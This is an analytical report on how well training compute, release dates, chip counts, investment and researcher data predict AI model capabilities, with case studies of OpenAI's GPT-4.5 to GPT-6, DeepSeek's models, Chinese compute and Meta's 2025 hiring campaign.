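Mertens and colleagues express this remainder as a difference in efficiency. Among models from the same developer, after adjusting for release period, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency performs as well as one at the 10th percentile trained with 41 times as much compute. In log-odds, the gap is 0.79 × log₁₀(41), or 1.27. If the less efficient model scores 70 percent, the more efficient one scores 89 percent with the same compute. Ten times as much compute would raise the less efficient model's score only to 84 percent.

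The uncertainty in the construction data affects scores less than the gap in efficiency does. The evidence on Colossus 1 left a range of more than five to one for Grok 3's training compute. By the same equation, a model that scores 70 percent at the lower end of that range would score about 11 points higher at the upper end. The gap in efficiency is worth 19 points, and satellite images can't help estimate it.

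By a rough calculation, the 41-fold gap implies a σ of about 0.5 in log-odds if efficiency follows a bell curve. With Edison's threshold of 2.5 σ, a developer relying on compute alone would need about 37 times the compute expected from the trend to produce a capability jump. Departures that large would be extraordinary, so most jumps probably come from gains in efficiency, perhaps combined with a smaller rise in compute. The spread among frontier models may well be narrower, because the 41-fold figure includes many small and specialised models, and some of the gap must come from errors in the compute estimates. Even if σ were half as large, a jump from compute alone would require about six times the expected amount.

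Part of the unpredictability comes from how benchmarks are scored. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) tested five families of fairly small models on multiple-choice benchmarks. A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text, and the probability of the correct answer rises quite regularly with compute. On ARC-Challenge, a science benchmark, the correlation between the two was above 0.75 for about 90 percent of the questions.

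A multiple-choice score, however, depends on whether the model gives the correct answer a higher probability than the few wrong ones listed. When the researchers compared the correct answer's probability with those of the listed wrong answers only, the share of questions with such a strong correlation fell to about 40 percent, and it fell further when they marked each answer right or wrong. More compute can also make a tempting wrong answer more probable, so a forecaster would have to predict the probabilities of both the right and wrong answers. Averaging over many benchmarks helps, according to other research that Schaeffer and colleagues cite, but a government worried about one dangerous ability needs a forecast for that ability in particular.

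### Compute against the calendar

Frontier models improve steadily enough that a forecaster could ignore compute and extrapolate from release dates alone. Compute data takes money and effort to collect, so it should give better forecasts than release dates do. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does, using 38 models and six benchmarks.

Two of the six methods compared predict a benchmark score directly, one from training compute and the other from release date. The other four first predict a general measure of ability, either Elo or PC-1, and then convert it into a benchmark score. Elo is a rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two models without knowing which is which. PC-1 is the single number that best summarises a model's results on the other benchmarks.

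To imitate a real forecast, Pimpale and colleagues sorted the models by date into four groups. They fitted each method to the oldest group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. The table gives the typical error (root-mean-square) for frontier models, where 0.10 equals ten percentage points.

| Method | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
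|---|---|---|
| Directly to the benchmark | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Through Elo | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Through PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

Release date predicted better than compute in both two-step methods, and by a wide margin in the one that used Elo. Compute predicted better in the direct method, but by less than one percentage point, which means little with so few frontier models. Some test periods lasted only about two months, so the table can't show how well either indicator predicts a year ahead.

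When Pimpale and colleagues scored predictions for all the models, not only those at the frontier, compute predicted better than release date, with an error of 0.102 against 0.146. This is unsurprising, because developers release large and small models in the same month, and the date can't distinguish them. Frontier models released around the same time differ much less in compute, because training compute at the frontier was rising steadily with time. The date also reflects better algorithms, which a compute figure leaves out. Since compute and date rose together in these data, the test could hardly have shown what compute adds when they don't.

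It also favored compute as an indicator because it used figures for models already released, which a government would have had to estimate beforehand. For many closed models, Epoch AI estimates compute from benchmark scores. When it checked this method on models of known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Such estimates are useless for early warning because they depend on the scores that compute is supposed to predict.

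In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues used the date-and-Elo method to forecast future benchmark scores. They left out compute because the developers of most frontier models no longer published it. One of their benchmarks was SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix real software bugs. They predicted that by January 2026 the best models would solve 54 percent of the tasks in a simple test setup and 87 percent with the most effective tools and prompts.

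The higher forecast was about six points too high. In November 2025 Anthropic reported 80.9 percent for Claude Opus 4.5, which was at or near the best published result at the start of January. The error was smaller than the method's typical 9.5 points, although defects in the benchmark make scores near the top hard to compare. Pimpale and colleagues had worried that their forecasts would be too low, because their method did not account for models that reason at length before answering. The lower forecast applies to their own setup, which stopped a model after 50 messages, so it can't be checked against developers' published scores.

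A forecast that only extends the trend in capabilities over time can be good enough for planning, but it will miss every jump. Compute could in principle predict a jump if the developer's compute grew unusually fast beforehand. GPT-4.5 looked like a chance to see this happen.

### The larger model and the stronger one

OpenAI had increased training compute about 100-fold with each whole-number generation of GPT. According to *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big*, GPT-4.5 took more compute, possibly ten times more, than GPT-4o, OpenAI's previous general model. OpenAI did not disclose the model's size or training data. Epoch AI believes the training run began in about May 2024 and ended in September, and bases its estimate of the cluster partly on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona. Someone who had identified the cluster in May would have had nine months' notice of the release,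 but Epoch AI's estimate came only after the model was out.

The nine months' notice would have been for a model that turned out rather disappointing. In *GPT-4.5*, a commentary written at the release, Interconnects admits it had expected the gains from this round of scaling to be obvious. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at programming than a smaller Anthropic model and regarded this as a disaster.

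Scaling had not necessarily failed. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow drew a trend through the eight text-only Llama 3 models that Meta released in 2024, which differ greatly in size but little in method. Extending the trend to ten times GPT-4's compute gave scores roughly equal to GPT-4.5's, or slightly lower. That agrees with the equation above, in which ten times the compute brings a worthwhile but not spectacular gain. GPT-4.5 looks inefficient for its size in Mertens and colleagues' analysis, but much of the shortfall disappears if Epoch AI's lower compute figures are right.

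GPT-5 came out less than six months after GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute, although the exact amounts are uncertain. GPT-5 still beat GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, such as programming and search, so an official who ranked the two models by training compute would have put them in the wrong order.

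The two models are also part of a longer pattern. Epoch AI finds that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, the training compute of the largest models grew about fivefold a year, or more than 50-fold in total. Yet most of the models that led in performance used less than three times as much compute as GPT-4. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than that but did not clearly beat its best rivals. An indicator based on the largest training run was therefore no longer tracking the best models.

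### o1, o3 and computing after pre-training

The separation began when developers changed how they trained language models. Until then, they had relied mostly on pre-training, in which a model learns to predict what comes next in huge amounts of text. A much smaller phase, post-training, then made the model helpful. According to Epoch AI, most models at that time took about 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training.

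In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, and in December it previewed a successor, o3. Both relied on reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens the behaviour that led to success. Mathematics and programming suit this method because software can check the answers. The model learns to work through a problem at length, try alternatives and correct its mistakes before it answers. Such models are called reasoning models.

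Their performance depends partly on inference compute. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o solved 12 percent of the problems in a competition for American school pupils. o1 solved 74 percent with one attempt per problem, 83 percent when it gave the most common of 64 answers, and 93 percent when a scoring program chose from 1,000 answers. The three o1 results come from the same trained model, so training compute was the same for each.

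Epoch AI illustrates the saving with a hypothetical developer that spends $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. With the new techniques, the developer could produce an equally good model with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training, reducing the total from $202 million to $22 million. Epoch AI stresses that the tenfold saving in pre-training is a rough estimate based on limited data and varies by benchmark.

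Outsiders would have found it almost impossible to detect the extra training behind the sixfold improvement in mathematics from compute figures. Epoch AI assumes that training each o-series model took between 1 and 30 percent of the compute used to train its base model, presumably GPT-4o or its smaller version. Its estimate for GPT-4o itself ranges from 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the extra training was smaller than the uncertainty about the base model.

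Mertens and colleagues left ten reasoning models, including o1, out of their data because they had no figures for inference compute. When they added those models back, compute was still the main driver of progress at the frontier, but its effect was weaker. Their estimate of 80 to 90 percent therefore fits the period before the shift to reasoning models better than the period after.

OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 and combined them with the advantages of a larger model, but Epoch AI thinks it lacked the time. Reinforcement learning needs many trial runs and specially made problems, and each trial takes longer with a larger model. Competitors were already ahead in programming. This is an inference, because OpenAI has not explained its choice. It is also uncertain what GPT-5's training compute should include. Developers can use a large model to write training material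 for a smaller one, and Epoch AI asks whether the larger model's compute should count towards the smaller model's total. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it trained GPT-5 this way.

### Compute outside the final run

So far "training compute" has meant the final run, which produces the model customers use. This amount is the easiest to attribute to a model, but it is a small part of the compute a developer uses. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. OpenAI spent about $5 billion that year on compute for research and training, and $1.8 billion on inference. These figures come from press reports of investor documents and include projections for the last quarter.

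GPT-4.5's final run cost an estimated $130 million to $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of the $5 billion research and training budget. The low estimate combines the lowest figures for price, cluster size and duration, and the high estimate combines the highest. For price, Epoch AI assumes $1.50 to $3 per H100 per hour.

The best reply to this counterexample is that a developer's total computing capacity is a better indicator than the size of its final training run. GPT-5 probably had a smaller final run than GPT-4.5, but OpenAI's total capacity had been rising all along, and its projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Finding out how to train a reasoning model takes thousands of experiments, and reinforcement learning takes a lot of computing because the model has to generate every attempt. Answering customers' questions also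 requires chips. The drawback is that total capacity does not show whether a developer is preparing one enormous model, a hundred experiments or cheaper service for its subscribers.

Reinforcement learning may also have used little compute only because it started at a small scale. Epoch AI cites an estimate that this compute grows tenfold every four months. At that pace, post-training that began at a hundredth of pre-training compute would equal it after eight months, and any further increase would need more chips or less pre-training. Epoch AI therefore predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5.

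The prediction seems to have come true. GPT-6 Astra began to reach customers in September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it the company's first training run on more than 100,000 chips, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026). OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits large investments in both pre-training and reinforcement learning. The chips were also newer and faster than the H100s used for GPT-4.5. If each matched 2.5 H100s, as Epoch AI assumes for xAI's GB200s, a 90-day run at 40 percent utilisation would use about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, above the range for GPT-4.5. OpenAI has published neither the length of the run nor its total compute, so this is only a plausible figure.

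An analyst who stopped using training compute as an indicator after GPT-5 would have been wrong again a year later. The link between training compute and capability had weakened while developers exploited a new source of improvement that needed little compute, and it may weaken again if they find another.

### When compute growth changes

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) considers what happens if compute stops following its trend, a case the backtest couldn't cover. It measures capability by time horizon, as estimated by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. On METR's software tasks, the best models' horizon at 50 percent reliability doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Compute also grew at a roughly constant rate over those years. If compute growth slows, a forecast based on compute will change, but one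 based on the date will not.

Their model has two parts:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and E is the compute used for experiments. A is the quality of the algorithms, measured by how far they multiply the effect of training compute. In the first line, better algorithms and more compute are interchangeable. The second says that experiments improve the algorithms. The exponent λ measures how strongly progress responds to extra experiments, and a larger β means that good ideas become harder to find more quickly. Because of β, a fixed supply of experimental compute produces ever slower progress. To keep algorithms improving at a steady rate, experimental compute has to keep growing, and the two growth rates settle into a constant ratio, λ/β. It follows that:

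growth of Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Here ε is the percentage by which the time horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1 percent and the algorithms stay the same. If ε, λ and β are constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues based their estimates of future compute on OpenAI's own spending projections to 2030, as reported in the press. On these figures, compute keeps growing at about its old pace until 2028 and then grows more slowly. If the old trend by date continued, models would complete one-month tasks half the time by 2029. With the slowdown, they would do so in 2033. For the same tasks at 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years.

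A slowdown in compute growth delays a milestone at 80 percent reliability more than the same milestone at 50 percent. At any given date a model's horizon is shorter at 80 percent, so more doublings remain when the slowdown starts. As a hypothetical example, suppose that compute growth halves and horizons double every 14 months instead of every seven. A milestone six doublings away when the slowdown begins then takes 84 months instead of 42, a delay of three and a half years. A milestone twelve doublings away is delayed by seven years.

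The argument depends on several assumptions:

- Experimental compute is the only thing that limits better algorithms. This rules out what Whitfill and colleagues call a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster without more chips.
- Compute for training and compute for experiments grow at the same rate.
- The effect of compute on the horizon stays constant, even for models far larger than those measured so far.
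- OpenAI's projections are right, and compute continues to grow after 2030 at the rate projected for 2029 to 2030.

Whitfill and colleagues could test only the third assumption, and only in part. They compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, where training methods barely change with size. A single slope for both families fitted the data well, explaining about 91 percent of the variation in horizons within each family. That rose to 95 percent when they adjusted for how efficiently developers had balanced model size and data. Ten times the compute made the horizon about 2.8 times as long. But the line flattened somewhat for the largest models. Allowing for this increased the delay for one-week tasks at 50 percent reliability from two years to seven, so even a slight bend in the curve greatly changes the projected dates.

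If progress depends on human researchers as well as chips, and OpenAI's staff grows 1.6-fold a year, the model predicts that halving compute growth would slow the time horizon's growth by about 45 percent instead of 50. The model excludes AI systems that do the research themselves, which might change the result a great deal.

METR's more recent measurements show horizons doubling faster than every seven months, so the projected dates are probably too late, with or without a slowdown. The acceleration is also hard to reconcile with the theory, because if ε and λ/β are constant, horizon growth can speed up only when compute growth does. The new method behind reasoning models may instead have raised the return on each unit of compute, which a compute-based forecast would have missed.

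The theory is useful for early warning because it applies to speedups as well as slowdowns. If a developer's compute starts growing faster than its past trend, its capabilities should later improve faster than their past trend. The equation leaves out the delay between the two because Whitfill and colleagues assume for simplicity that compute takes effect at once, though they note that some delay is inevitable. A government would need to know the delay, because that is how much warning it would have. It could measure the delay by recording each developer's total compute every quarter and comparing changes in compute growth with later changes in the rate of capability improvement, but developers rarely publish their compute figures.

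## DeepSeek's strong models from little visible compute

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer founded in 2023, is unusual in publishing enough about its models for outsiders to calculate how much compute their main training runs took. It also releases them as open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. But it publishes this information with the model or afterwards, so anyone who wanted a warning before DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 had to find it elsewhere.

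### From V2 to the market fall

In May 2024 DeepSeek released V2, which has 236 billion parameters but uses only 21 billion of them for each token (a word or word fragment). This design, called a mixture of experts, saves computing. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) reprints the abstracts of the company's first five papers. In these abstracts, DeepSeek claimed that V2 was much stronger than its previous large model and cost 42.5 percent less to train. In June it claimed that Coder-V2, a version for programming, beat GPT-4 Turbo and other closed models on coding and mathematics benchmarks.

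On 20 November 2024 DeepSeek released R1-Lite-Preview on its chat website. It was a reasoning model like OpenAI's o1, whose preview had come out ten weeks earlier. DeepSeek claimed similar results in mathematics and promised to release open models later, but published no paper. V3, a general model, came out on 26 December with a detailed technical report. R1, the full reasoning model, followed on 20 January 2025.

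A week later Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent. The company lost about $600 billion in market value, which Zegart and Johnston call the largest one-day loss in US corporate history.

DeepSeek claimed only that R1 was comparable on reasoning tasks to the version of o1 that OpenAI had released in December, and OpenAI had already previewed the stronger o3 before R1's release, so R1 was not a capability jump at the frontier. The surprise was that a little-known company with limited access to advanced chips had caught up with o1 so quickly and then released the model for free. DeepSeek also published its method. An experimental version, R1-Zero, learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, without first training on worked examples.

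### V3's training compute and its cost

The factor of six in Mertens and colleagues' compute formula stands for two operations per parameter to process each token and four to work out how the parameter should change. Only active parameters, those the model uses for a given token, count. V3 has 37 billion of them, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024):

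6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 used about 140 times as much training compute as V3, and that GPT-4o, which V3 roughly matched in DeepSeek's own tests, used three to fifteen times as much. That gap is large but not unheard of, since Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold difference in efficiency between models from the same developer.

The hardware figures give a similar answer. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, which Nvidia designed to comply with US export rules. Pre-training took 2.664 million chip-hours, or 54 days. With the speed and utilisation assumed earlier for Colossus 1:

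2,048 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × (54 × 86,400) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is only 16 percent above the first result, so the method would have worked for anyone who knew about the cluster, but the cluster was hard to find. At Colossus 1's ratio of 300 MW to 220,000 chips, its 2,048 chips would need less than 3 MW, and Epoch AI has trouble finding sites below 100 MW.

The famous cost figure comes from the same chip-hours. DeepSeek added 119,000 hours for teaching V3 to handle longer texts and 5,000 for post-training, then multiplied the total by an assumed rent of $2 an hour:

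2.788 million hours × $2 = $5.576 million

DeepSeek states that this figure covers only V3's official training and leaves out earlier research and trial runs. Because it is a notional rent, it also leaves out salaries and what the company paid for its chips. It doesn't include the cost of developing the R1-series model that provided material for V3's post-training.

Zegart and Johnston cite experts who put the true cost of compute closer to half a billion dollars. At $2 per chip per hour, that would pay for about 28,500 chips for a year. It is fairer to compare V3's $5.6 million with the cost of GPT-4.5's final run than with American companies' total spending, as many people did. Even the lowest estimate for that run, $130 million, is far more than V3's figure.

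Outsiders knew little about how many chips DeepSeek had in total. High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund behind DeepSeek, had reportedly bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's older A100s before the US restricted them. Only after the market fall, at the end of January 2025, did SemiAnalysis estimate that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, including much weaker versions made for China. That was nearly 25 times the number of chips in the cluster DeepSeek had disclosed.

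### What the evidence offered beforehand

Analysts could not have identified DeepSeek from even perfect import statistics. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China bought about 116,000 H800s in the year before the US banned them. V3's cluster contained less than 2 percent of that number.

Investment data were no more useful. High-Flyer funded DeepSeek, which therefore didn't need outside investors and had no funding rounds to report. An official might reasonably have taken the lack of large investors as a sign of weakness. DeepSeek sought outside funding only after it had built strong models. In April 2026, Qu reported in the Wall Street Journal article *China’s DeepSeek Launches Long-Awaited AI Model* that the company was seeking at least $300 million in its first external fundraising. Investors told the Journal that the valuation would depend on how well the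 latest models performed.

Evidence about DeepSeek's researchers was available, but nobody had compiled it. Zegart and Johnston, of Stanford University's Hoover Institution, studied everyone named on the five papers that DeepSeek published between January 2024 and February 2025. They counted 223 people, found 211 of them in OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research, and could trace the institutions of 201. Of these, 197 (98 percent) had worked or studied at a Chinese institution, and 111 (55 percent) had never done so anywhere else. Only 49, about a quarter, had ever had an American affiliation, and most of them had spent just one year in the United States.

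Press reports had described DeepSeek's team as young and untested. Zegart and Johnston disagree, because the median DeepSeek author had 249 citations and an h-index of 7 (seven papers with at least seven citations each). The median author on OpenAI's o1 safety report had 338 citations but a slightly lower h-index of 6.

OpenAlex may have merged the records of people who share a name. The American affiliations include a children's hospital, a fuel-cell manufacturer and several drug companies, which are unlikely affiliations for language-model researchers. Merging would make foreign experience look more common than it was, so the share who had never left China could be higher than 55 percent. It could also inflate the citation counts.

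Zegart and Johnston collected their data in February 2025, after R1's release. Much of it was available earlier, since V2's paper had named 156 authors in May 2024. But a list of capable, mostly Chinese-trained researchers would not have shown what they were about to build. The study also doesn't compare them with researchers at other Chinese developers. Researchers also tend to be cited more after they succeed. The Hoover Institution reports in its June 2026 update, which covers 356 authors, that the median citation count has risen to 681, partly because other researchers cited DeepSeek's work from 2025. The share with purely Chinese careers barely changed, at 53.5 percent of the 271 with known affiliations.

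DeepSeek's papers were the best early evidence. By mid-2024, a specialist could have learned from them how DeepSeek trained strong models cheaply. After the November preview, anyone could try its reasoning model. A month before the market fell, V3's report disclosed the 2,048 chips and the $5.576 million training cost, and it named the R1 series.

Public information was largely enough to anticipate the market fall, because investors reacted to facts that had been available for weeks. It was also enough to anticipate R1 from 20 November, 61 days before the release. Before then, the public evidence was much weaker. V2 was evidence of efficient training in general, but reinforcement learning for long reasoning was a separate advance that OpenAI had shown to the public only in September. DeepSeek's total chip stock, which would have indicated how many experiments it could run, was never public.

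DeepSeek is also easier to pick out in hindsight than it was at the time. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) describes an industry split among dozens of developers, a situation Chinese state media called the "Hundred Model War". Many of these developers also published papers with good benchmark results. Without a count of how many such papers led to nothing remarkable, the false-alarm rate of a signal like V2's is unknown.

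### V4 and the lag of open models

After R1 the world watched DeepSeek closely, but predicting its next major model was still difficult. According to Qu, the company repeatedly delayed the release. It finally previewed V4 in April 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), its technical report, gives V4-Pro 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens of training data:

6 × (49 × 10⁹) × (33 × 10¹²) ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

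This is three times V3's compute and just under 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold above which EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The calculation leaves out post-training, which could raise the total above that threshold.

DeepSeek estimated that V4 trailed the best models in reasoning by three to six months. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, put the overall lag at about eight. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* explains the method, which comes from school examinations. Each model i has an ability θ and each task j a difficulty δ, and the two determine the chance of success:

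P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI fitted these values to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then converted ability to a scale on which every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4 multiplies the odds by about 12.5, so if V4 solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 percent of the time. CAISI found V4 closest to GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

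The choice of benchmarks explains much of the disagreement. V4 scored 90 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, and Opus 4.6 scored 91. On PortBench, an unpublished programming test built by CAISI, V4 scored 44 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 60. DeepSeek selected the benchmarks in its own report, whereas CAISI committed to its set before seeing the results. DeepSeek was also using the model to raise money, which gave it a reason to present the model favorably.

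CAISI is not neutral either, because it belongs to a government that competes with China. But it repeated DeepSeek's GPQA test to check that it was running the model properly, and it reported results in DeepSeek's favour. NIST's earlier *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* judged the company's models worse than American ones on both cost and performance, but CAISI later found V4 cheaper than its closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks.

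Epoch AI estimates that open models trail the frontier by about four months. This does not necessarily contradict CAISI's longer estimate, because Epoch AI compares open models with the best models of any kind, while CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones. R1 came out 130 days after o1-preview, which fits Epoch AI's estimate.

The lag can itself be a useful indicator. If it stays between four and eight months, officials who see a worrying ability in a new closed model can expect a downloadable model to have it within that time. They would not know which developer would release that model, and they could not rely on the original company's safeguards, since users can alter a model they run themselves.

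DeepSeek's next release again showed that model size is a poor guide to capability. DeepSeek (2026) announced V4.1-Flash on 10 September and claimed that it outperformed V4-Pro, although it uses at most 16 billion active parameters and V4-Pro uses 49 billion. The company attributed the improvement to a new design, better pre-training methods and more reinforcement learning.

In November, the Chinese technology site 快科技 reported in *期待已久的大的终于出现了* (2026) that DeepSeek had begun testing a larger model, V4.1-Pro, on some users. The main evidence came from a software developer who ran his own 50 tasks on the service labelled V4 Pro. It passed 32, compared with 24 for the August version. But DeepSeek had announced in September that it would send all V4-Pro requests from programmers to V4.1-Flash until V4.1-Pro was ready. The developer may therefore have tested V4.1-Flash, which had been public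 for two months. Some of the eight-task difference could also be due to luck.

### How much Chinese compute is visible

Horinger, a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, is large enough to study from above. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November 2026, estimates that it holds 81,000 H100-equivalents and uses 170 MW of IT power. Builders began clearing the land on 8 October 2023, and the first building was running by 11 June 2025. Two more were running by August 2026, which raised capacity from 19,000 to 81,000.

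Epoch AI applied its usual imagery method and found unusually good clues that the buildings were in use. Spinning fans leave coloured smears in satellite images, and working cooling towers give off vapour. In March 2026, one building had cooling towers but no vapour, and a crane still stood over it. Epoch AI therefore did not count it until May, when the fans were turning and cars were parked outside. A local government notice helped date the completion of another building.

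The chips inside are harder to identify. Epoch AI assumes they are two models of Huawei's Ascend chip, based on what was available. For the newest building, it takes 76 percent of a reported capacity of 100,000 chips, because 76 percent of racks were reportedly in use across the wider Horinger district. The evidence doesn't show which developers use the site, or whether they train models there or serve customers.

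In 2025, Huawei's chips were less likely to be used for training than for inference. Blablová and Rahman report that Chinese companies often kept their scarce Nvidia chips for large training runs and used Huawei's for inference, because Huawei's software was unreliable. Developers used Western hardware to train over 90 percent of a set of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024. In theory, Horinger could repeat V3's pre-training in less than a day and a half. Outsiders could follow Horinger's construction for years, but the cluster that trained V3 was too small for them to notice.

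Horinger holds only about 3 percent of the compute that ChinaTalk estimates China can use. ChinaTalk added up the chips from each source, in H100-equivalents:

| Source of chips | Central estimate | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal foreign purchases | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese manufacturers | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Rented access abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
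| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on how much compute Chinese models need, also came to about 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging, but ChinaTalk expects the figure to be right only within a factor of ten. News of a single alleged smuggling plot raised its central estimate for chips smuggled in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000. The largest category, rented access, consists mostly of chips outside China, which satellite images of Chinese sites would not show.

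A reader's comment on the article cites a Chinese official's figure of 1.59 million petaflops (1.59 × 10²¹ operations per second) for the end of 2025. If this refers to 16-bit calculations, it equals about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, close to ChinaTalk's total for chips inside China, but if it refers to 8-bit, it equals only 800,000.

Chip counts also don't measure how much useful work the chips do. On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek published live figures for V4.1-Flash on Huawei's Ascend 950DT. Each chip earned about 37 percent as much per hour as an unnamed competing chip, according to *DeepSeek公开华为晶片推理数据 国产算力商业化提速* in the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao. HK01's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰推理代碼 罕見披露國產晶片真實性能及收入* reports that many in the industry believe the competing chip is Nvidia's B200 or GB200.

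If they are right, the Huawei chip performed better than its raw speed suggests. In its projection for Horinger, Epoch AI counts each 950DT as about half an H100, or a fifth of a B200. Inference depends heavily on fast memory, but the H100-equivalent measures only arithmetic, so it may understate how many users Chinese data centres can serve. DeepSeek did not disclose how many of the chips it uses.

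### Case record

If the event to predict was a Chinese developer catching up with o1, DeepSeek's November preview correctly signaled it two months before R1's release. Data on chips and investment did not. Those data also did not indicate an advance in the frontier, which was correct because R1 did not advance it.

| Date | Kind of evidence | What it showed | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to January 2025 | Investment | No outside funding round | No signal before R1 |
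| May 2024 | Paper and benchmarks | V2, a strong model at low training cost | Eight months before R1 |
| June 2024 | Paper and benchmarks | Coder-V2, ahead of GPT-4 Turbo in DeepSeek's own tests | Seven months before R1 |
| 20 November 2024 | Limited release | R1-Lite-Preview, close to o1-preview in mathematics | 61 days before R1 |
| 26 December 2024 | Chips | V3's 2,048 H800s and $5.576 million | 25 days before R1, 32 before the market fall |
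| End of January 2025 | Chips | Estimated access to 50,000 chips | After R1 and the market fall |
| April 2025 | Researchers | More than half of DeepSeek's authors trained and employed only in China | Three months after R1 |
| April 2026 | Investment | First search for outside funding | Same month as V4's preview |
| May 2026 | Benchmarks | V4 about eight months behind the frontier | After V4's preview |
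| August 2026 | Site | 81,000 H100-equivalents at Horinger | No known link to a particular model |
| November 2026 | Reported limited testing | Possible V4.1-Pro, perhaps confused with V4.1-Flash | Unresolved |

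## Researcher movements in the case of Meta's 2025 hiring

Newspapers followed Meta's hiring campaign in the summer of 2025 almost day by day, ten months before the new team released anything. By contrast, few people paid attention to DeepSeek's researchers until its models became famous.

Meta had fallen behind other AI developers. Its Llama 4 models disappointed users in April 2025, and it had no reasoning model. *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Meta later admitted using specialised, unreleased versions of Llama 4 to raise its published benchmark scores.

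### The campaign of June to August 2025

The first public sign came on 8 June 2025, when *Meta in talks for Scale AI investment that could top $10 billion* (Carnevali, Ghaffary and colleagues, 2025) reported Meta's negotiations with Scale AI, which supplies developers with training data that human workers have labelled or written. Two days later, the New York Times reported that Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, would lead a new Meta group focused on "superintelligence", or AI that surpasses human abilities.

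On 12 June the companies confirmed both reports, announcing that Meta would pay $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale and that Wang would join Meta with a small group of colleagues (O'Brien, 2025, *Meta ramps up AI efforts by paying $14.3 billion*). Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) cites unnamed sources for a slightly higher price and adds that the shares have no voting rights. In its 2025 results, Meta (2026) reported buying $18.3 billion of stakes in unlisted companies, compared with $11 million in 2024, which is consistent with either price.

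On 30 June Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told staff in a memo that all the company's AI teams would form Meta Superintelligence Labs. Wang would lead it with Nat Friedman, a former head of GitHub. Zuckerberg named 11 recruits and described their earlier work. *Meta's New Superintelligence Division* (Jackson, 2025) counts seven from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind, one from Anthropic and one from Sesame, a smaller AI company.

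The memo, which Fortune (2025) published in full, is good evidence of who had joined but was less reliable about what Meta would release. Zuckerberg described planned progress on Llama 4.1 and 4.2, but Meta's next new model was Muse Spark, in April 2026. He also wrote that a small new group would try to "get to the frontier in the next year or so", and this forecast was much more accurate.

The team's full size is uncertain. Neowin's *Meta's Superintelligence team staffed by 50% Chinese talent, 40% ex-OpenAI* relays a list of 44 staff that an X user attributed to an anonymous Meta employee. Forty percent of 44 would be about 18 people from OpenAI. *What's really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs* puts that number at no more than ten.

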